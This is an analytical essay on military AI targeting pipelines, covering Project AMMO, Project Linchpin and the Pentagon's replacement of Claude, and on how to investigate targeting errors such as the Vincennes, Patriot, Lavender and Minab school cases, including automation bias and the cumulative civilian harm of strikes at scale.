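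### Project AMMO

The best-documented military pipeline is the US Navy's Project AMMO, which updates the models that find mines in data from underwater drones. The task is narrower than Maven's, but drift is also a serious problem because the seabed varies by region. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave the Red Sea and Hawaii as examples in a case study by Latent AI, one of the vendors.

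The unit gave prototype agreements to five companies in 2022, and by April 2024 each had deployed its part of the pipeline, Verdict reports. In April 2025 the project received another $16.5 million and was expanding beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A year later the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab, the main vendor, a contract worth up to $99.7 million. The software combines sonar and camera data and lets the Navy monitor models in the field and send corrections, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026).

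All the accounts describe much faster updates, but their figures differ. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an exercise in autumn 2023 showed a 97 percent reduction from six months, or about five and a half days. Latent AI claims an 18-fold reduction, or about ten days from the same starting point. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* separates retraining, which fell from 12 months to 6 days, from deployment to the drones, which fell from 6 months to 6 days. Another account of the company's work, *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, gives two weeks for each step. The figures may come from different dates, or the companies may have used different start and end points for their measurements.

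None of these accounts gives precision or recall before and after an update, the number of updates, or how often an update made a model worse. Bloomberg reports Campbell's statement that the technology halved the time needed to search the sea floor for mines. A faster search is valuable to a crew but could also miss more mines. Latent AI says it made the models run four times faster on the drones' hardware and use 20 percent less power. Optimising a model this way can change its answers, so the Navy has to run the regression tests on the optimised version.

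In a Reuters story carried by Military Times, Domino's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. This is believable if somebody already has labelled sonar images of Iranian mines. Otherwise, collecting them will probably take most of the time, and a faster pipeline won't speed that up much.

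### Project Linchpin

The Army wanted Project Linchpin to provide one pipeline for many tools. A colonel on the project said it would be "prohibitively expensive" for every programme office to build its own, and the Army chose TITAN, a ground station that processes targeting data, as the first user, ExecutiveGov reported. War on the Rocks' *Pipeline as a Product* (2023) described the project as a commercial pipeline adapted to a secure government environment. Soldiers would be able to see a model's status "like a car’s dashboard" and send feedback, according to War on the Rocks. Such a dashboard can show only what somebody has measured, and without ground truth it can't show how often the model is wrong.

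*Project Linchpin* (U.S. Army, 2024), a set of slides from April 2024, put the project in the planning phase of the Pentagon's software-buying process. The Army expected it to become a program of record by 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. In October 2025, Brigadier General Kevin Chaney said the project would "probably get rebranded" as "AI and ML tools", but insisted that the Army would keep the capability. *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) also reported that the Army would fold the project into its next-generation command network, NGC2. A month later, *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (European Security & Defence, 2025) still used the old name and described the project as a way to spare individual programmes from writing their own standards.

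No measured update times or accuracy results from Linchpin appear to be public. The nearest thing is a vendor's claim about NGC2. Striveworks (2026) said in a press release that its software lets operators detect drift and retrain or adapt models "in minutes rather than months", even when disconnected. Training a small model may well take minutes, but finding and labelling the 1,570 cases in the earlier example would take far longer. A unit that retrains its own copy overnight also has a version that nobody else has tested.

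### When the vendor's model changes

When the Navy retrains a mine detector, it can look at the training data and compare the old and new model files. A force that uses a commercial language model may have neither the training data nor the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), in which case it can only compare outputs. It also has no obvious list of changes to check, because a new language model can differ from the old one on every task at once.

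The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the biggest public case. A memorandum of 6 March 2026 gave commanders 180 days to remove it and allowed only the department's chief information officer to grant exceptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). On 10 September, a few days after the deadline, Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that all of Maven's had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

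This was faster than some people close to the work had expected. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a contractor estimated that recertification could take months, and the head of a security company thought certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Either the longer estimate was too pessimistic, existing approvals covered the new models, or officials shortened the process. The public record doesn't show which, and it contains no regression results from the switch.

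From early March, 25 "power users" tried the candidates side by side, according to JBizNews' *Pentagon Tests Rival AI Models In Race To Replace Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report. According to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), an official said that the models responded differently to the same prompts and that adapting the prompts to each model helped, but declined to give any metrics. If each of the 25 had named a favourite out of two models, at least 18 would have had to agree for the result to be statistically reliable. Even then, the vote would measure preference, and people can prefer a tool whose errors they are worse at catching, as the experiment with pictures of meals showed.

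Michael told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both", but in March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Neither statement is a test result. Breaking Defense reported that Michael argued in March that the leading models were proving largely interchangeable, but CSIS quotes him as saying in the same month that they had different strengths. The trial with power users suggests that the models do differ.

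If the models do differ, a fair test has to evaluate each one together with its prompts. Testers should first run the new model with the old prompts to see what would break on the day of the switch. They should then run it with prompts written for it to see what it can do. Parts of Maven needed more than new prompts. It used workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

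Users also have habits that suit the old model. People will check for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes new ones, as an expert warned in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Two models each make 20 errors in 500 summaries, and analysts have learned to catch 80 percent of wrong dates but only 20 percent of wrong places:

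| | Wrong dates | Wrong places | Errors that analysts miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 16 | 4 | About 6 |
| New model | 4 | 16 | About 14 |

A regression test that only counted errors would show no difference, even though more than twice as many errors would reach the commander. Testers should therefore sort errors by type and, before the switch, tell users which types have become more common.

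The number of tests grows with the number of models. Defense One (2026) reported one prediction that separate models would serve code generation, data analysis, supply and targeting. If a headquarters used three models for four tasks each and every model changed four times a year, it would need 48 retests a year. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models would add to the pressure. Some software makes models technically easy to swap. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes the "plug-and-play" design of COA-GPT, an Army planning testbed, which lets researchers exchange components without rebuilding the rest. But the old test scores no longer apply once researchers put in a different model.

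How Maven handles all this is mostly unknown. In a March memorandum, Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg promised that program-of-record status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance, ArcaMax reported. By August the Pentagon had appointed Army Colonel Molly Solsbury as program director, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). No update schedule, set of regression tests or rollback procedure appears to be public. U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *TM-50M — Advanced Machine Learning Engineering* (2026) would train engineers in automated MLOps on Maven, but it is a draft marked unofficial, so it doesn't show what the Army does.

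Central control would be incomplete anyway because, according to CSIS, Maven includes a no-code tool, Maven Logic, that people can use to build, test and release functions that run on language models. A logistics officer might have written a prompt in March that worked well with Claude but has given slightly wrong results since the switch to another model. The programme can test such functions only if it keeps a list of them and each has an owner with a few stored test cases.

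Rolling back an update is also harder than it was with the launcher finder. MeriTalk reports that a federal appeals court on 25 September upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, so Maven can't simply return to Claude if one of the new models starts producing made-up grid references. The headquarters needs a second permitted model that has passed the same tests, or enough trained staff to write the summaries by hand until the engineers find the fault.

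## Investigating errors in operations

After a bad strike, engineers may find that the model worked as designed and that the cause was an outdated record, a rushed review or an order. An investigator has to distinguish these causes, because retraining a model that finds launchers won't help if a commander has told his staff to approve anything it scores above 60 percent.

### Six questions and the logs that answer them

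| Question | Logs needed | What can mislead the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| What did the data say? | Every record, image and report as it stood at the time, with dates and sources | Staff may have corrected the database after the strike |
| What did the tool display? | The version, settings and prompts, and a recording of the screen, including alerts | A newer version may give a different answer |
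| What did the operator know? | Radio calls, chat messages, briefings, files opened, and an early interview | She may have opened a file without reading it |
| How long did the review take? | The times when the recommendation appeared, when she opened each source and when she decided | Someone else may have reviewed the target earlier |
| What orders set the acceptance threshold? | Dated orders on confidence scores, civilian harm, the age of records and who may override a warning | Commanders may give such orders orally |
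| Would a person without the tool have erred too? | The original case file, and decisions on similar cases with the tool's output hidden | Reviewers may already know how the strike ended |

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a fuel truck 20 seconds after the tool wrongly labels it a launcher. The time stamp alone would suggest carelessness, so investigators need the rest of the log to choose a remedy. If two analysts had studied the vehicle for 40 minutes the day before and she was only confirming that it hadn't moved, the remedy would be better images. If nobody else had looked at it, the remedy would be more reviewers. If she was under orders not to spend longer on any score above 90 percent, the order would need to change.

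The headquarters has to copy these records before it rolls back the model or corrects the database, since both can destroy evidence.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military aircraft.

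The ship had recorded its radar tracks, so the Navy's inquiry could compare the crew's reports with them. The officers' large displays didn't show altitude. A sailor had to read it as a number on a smaller screen, so the captain could miss the correct altitude even though it was in the computer.

The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

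The crew's thinking is harder to determine. According to the West Point study described earlier, the crew rejected the system's identification, which would be algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, write more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. A crew that reads the correct altitude but disbelieves it needs better reasons to trust the system, while one that never takes the number in needs a clearer display or fewer tasks at once. Investigators can't tell from radar recordings which of these happened.

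A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. If time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy. The manual is three years too late to show what this crew had learned, but investigators should look for rules like this because they set an acceptance threshold.

### Patriot, 2003

The Army's Patriot missile system works much like Aegis, but the Army trained its crews to rely on it more. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and shot them down, killing three airmen.

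In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed a series of human and machine failures, and found the displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy badly suited to the mission. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

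In some of the incidents, a person confirmed the engagement of a track that the system had already misidentified. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. An official record of "human approval" would be accurate here, but it would provide very little information about how well the crew had checked the target.

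The only way to find out whether the crew would have fired without the system's classification is to give other crews the same fast, unidentified track and the same minute to decide, but without it. Telling operators to be more sceptical is not a general remedy, because it might have helped the Patriot crews but done nothing for the crew of the Vincennes.

### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli systems used in Gaza from 2023 raise the same questions, but the public evidence about them is much poorer. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender scores people. An investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had reportedly approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred of the people it marked and finding that about 90 percent were correctly identified. Reviews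 of each target reportedly took about 20 seconds and served mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Neither side has published the logs that could resolve the dispute, and no official inquiry into either system appears to be public.

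If the reported figures are right, 37,000 reviews of 20 seconds each take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish them in less than three working days. At 90 percent precision, the system would wrongly mark 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Confirming that a target is male would catch few of these mistakes, since most men in Gaza don't belong to an armed group.

The West Point researchers, as mentioned earlier, blame the confidence levels that commanders accepted more than hasty review. The two explanations are compatible, and good logs would let an investigator compare them. An invented result might look like this:

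| Share of approved targets that were wrong | 20-second review | 20-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence threshold | 10 percent | 9 percent |
| Low confidence threshold | 40 percent | 37 percent |

Here the threshold matters far more than review time. If long reviews had cut the 40 percent to 15 percent, haste would be a large part of the problem. But officers may have spent longer on doubtful cases, so the investigator would have to compare people with similar evidence against them. The investigator would also have to establish who was a militant, which may be impossible. The army's 90 percent figure would apply only to the threshold used in its sample.

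### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign in Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Most of the later details come from anonymous officials.

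The outdated record is the best-supported part of the story, because satellite images show how the site changed. The school and a Revolutionary Guard base were one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence divided them and there was a separate entrance, and in December 2025 dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

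*Minab School Strike*, the Free Press Journal's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures, but also that targeting staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. These details are hard to reconcile, because an image from 2019 should have shown the football field. Either the image was older than reported or nobody recognised what was in it. Investigators need the image itself to determine which, because newer imagery would fix the first problem but perhaps not the second.

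The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that people reviewed the site several times without updating the database. It is unclear whether Central Command used an optional vetting process that checks the intelligence behind a target. According to CNN's sources, a senior officer had to approve any target with an alert that its record was old, and commanders in a hurry gave that approval.

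No member of Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm looked at the site before the attack, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's investigation. The team had shrunk from ten people to one, Aydogan reports, although Straight Arrow News says officials later refilled a handful of posts.

#### What part did AI play?

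Bloomberg, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes of the error. According to Zee News, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to notice outdated or contradictory intelligence. Maven had also helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. This doesn't contradict the officials, since staff can rely on software for a check it was never designed to make.

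The staff at Central Command reportedly took the lack of a warning as a sign that a record was sound. This is closer to an omission error than to the automation bias in most experiments, where people accept a wrong answer. If CNN is right, another system did give a warning and commanders overrode it. The same strike may therefore have involved too much trust in one piece of software and too little in another.

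The role of language models in the Minab school strike is unclear. *The Washington Post* reported that Claude helped to generate targets, but *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer, says that Claude does not create them directly. No public source shows whether any model ranked or summarised the Minab site. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that the reporting does not establish that AI decided on its own to attack the school.

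Former officials blamed people in a Semafor report published the month after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). According to the report, the base would have been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If so, a planner without Maven would have seen the same wrong label.

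But this comparison assumes the number of targets stays the same. Without the software, the staff might not have prepared more than 1,000 targets for the first day, and might have left a low-priority fixed site until somebody had updated its record. So even if Maven had nothing to do with the wrong label, it may have been one reason the missiles hit the school that day.

Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible. Testers could check it with other sites whose use has changed, but no such test seems to be public.

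#### The unfinished inquiry

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted a first version in April. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Defense Intelligence Agency had still not received an order for the full review of imagery and other intelligence that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One of Cohen's sources said the inquiry and the review could have run in parallel. An American official disagreed, saying the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review and that the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years.

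In mid-October, officials were planning to hold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

Outside bodies have meanwhile reached legal conclusions about the strike. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Neither conclusion depends on whether the error began with a person or with software, so neither helps much in deciding what to fix.

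### Why automation bias is hard to prove

A log records an approval the same way whether the officer trusted the tool too much, checked the target and made an honest mistake, or followed an order to approve it. Interviews help, but an officer who faces punishment has a reason to say that the tool's display was misleading, and her commander has a reason to say that she should have checked the target. Hindsight also affects judgments of the error. For example, anyone who already knows that a building was a school will find the football field next to it an obvious clue.

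Even good experimental data can't establish whether a tool caused a particular error. Suppose that, given equal time, analysts wrongly approve 30 of every 100 mistaken targets without a tool and 40 with it. If the tool never prevents a wrong approval, 30 of those 40 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the tool caused any particular one is (40 − 30) / 40, or 25 percent. If it does prevent some, it must cause more than ten extra errors to reach the same total, so 25 percent is a minimum. An inquiry that had to find a cause "more likely than not" couldn't attribute a particular wrong approval to the tool on this evidence, even though the tool had raised wrong approvals by a third.

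Investigators can learn more by replaying the decision with other planners. They could disguise the case, mix it with ordinary ones and give it to 40 planners, half with the tool and half without. If 14 of the 20 without the tool caught the error and only 5 of the 20 with it did, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.01). Investigators would then know that the tool makes planners more likely to miss this kind of error, but not what the original officer was thinking.

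### Errors that harmed nobody

Most mistakes are never investigated. Suppose a headquarters approves 200 wrong targets in a campaign. In 120 cases the missile hits an empty shed or an old wreck, in 60 a pilot notices the mistake and turns back, and in 20 the missile kills civilians. If only those 20 lead to an inquiry, the headquarters learns from a tenth of its errors. These cases will also be mostly in towns, so engineers who train the tool on them may improve it there but not in forests.

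People have little reason to record near misses. A pilot who turned back has another mission to fly, and an analyst who reports her own near miss may fear it will hurt her chances of promotion. A force can make reporting easier by not punishing those who report, as civil aviation often does.

It can also audit targets at random, including some that drew no complaint. If 2 percent of 13,000 target records were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about six errors, with only about a 0.2 percent chance of containing none. The auditors should also check some rejected targets, because otherwise they won't see when officers refuse good advice.

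### From findings to tests, training and rules

A finding is useful only if it changes something. The cases above suggest changes such as these:

| Finding | New test | Training | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old record hides a change of use | Old military labels paired with newer images of schools and clinics | Exercise files that contain such records | No strike on a building without a recent image |
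| A crew misses correct information | Crews report whether an aircraft is climbing while they handle other tasks | Drills with airliners near a sea fight | A second person reads out the altitude before anyone fires |
| The system misclassifies a friendly aircraft | Allied aircraft with failed transponders | Drills that include false alarms | Automatic mode only when that type of threat is likely |

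As with other test data, testers should withhold some of the new cases from the engineers, such as a clinic in a former barracks.

Palantir has reportedly added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, but that doesn't show how many it missed. The function could also strengthen the expectation, which officials described, that the software will detect incorrect records. Before staff rely on it, testers should give it a few hundred records with known errors and tell users what share it caught.

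Investigators also have to share findings in time to prevent further errors. The two fatal Patriot shoot-downs happened ten days apart, and the Defense Science Board reported two years later. In the Minab case, Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them. Investigators may have good reasons to protect witnesses and evidence, but they could still send out a one-page warning within days, without naming anyone, that the database may contain sites whose use has changed.

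### The argument from scale

Some critics would object to these tools even if every recommendation were sound. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 a day. Suppose each strike is lawful, the information is correct, and a commander accepts an expected 0.5 civilian deaths per strike as proportionate to the military gain. The expected total is 50 deaths after 100 strikes and 5,000 after 10,000. Nobody may have decided that 5,000 deaths were acceptable, because each commander judged only one strike.

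The military gain may also shrink as the target list grows. Destroying the first ten launchers could prevent an attack, while the thousandth target may be a storeroom that would have made no difference. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that these systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders have confused such strikes with winning.

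More precise information can reduce harm. Software that compares a target list with public maps might have flagged the school in Minab, and better tracking can let a commander wait until a launcher has left a village. If a tool halves civilian deaths per strike, it saves many lives as long as the number of strikes stays the same. But if the number of strikes rises tenfold, total deaths rise fivefold, and deaths per strike would have to fall by 90 percent to keep the total constant.

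Defenders can answer that more strikes early on might shorten a war, or replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. Iran is not an encouraging example so far. O'Connor writes that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. But one war can't settle the question, because nobody knows how it would have gone with fewer strikes.

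The reply is right about the harm from each strike, but someone still needs to judge the total. Counts of targets struck and hours saved don't measure that harm, so a headquarters could keep separate totals of the civilian deaths it expects and those it later confirms, and require a senior commander to reconsider the campaign when either total reaches a limit set in advance.
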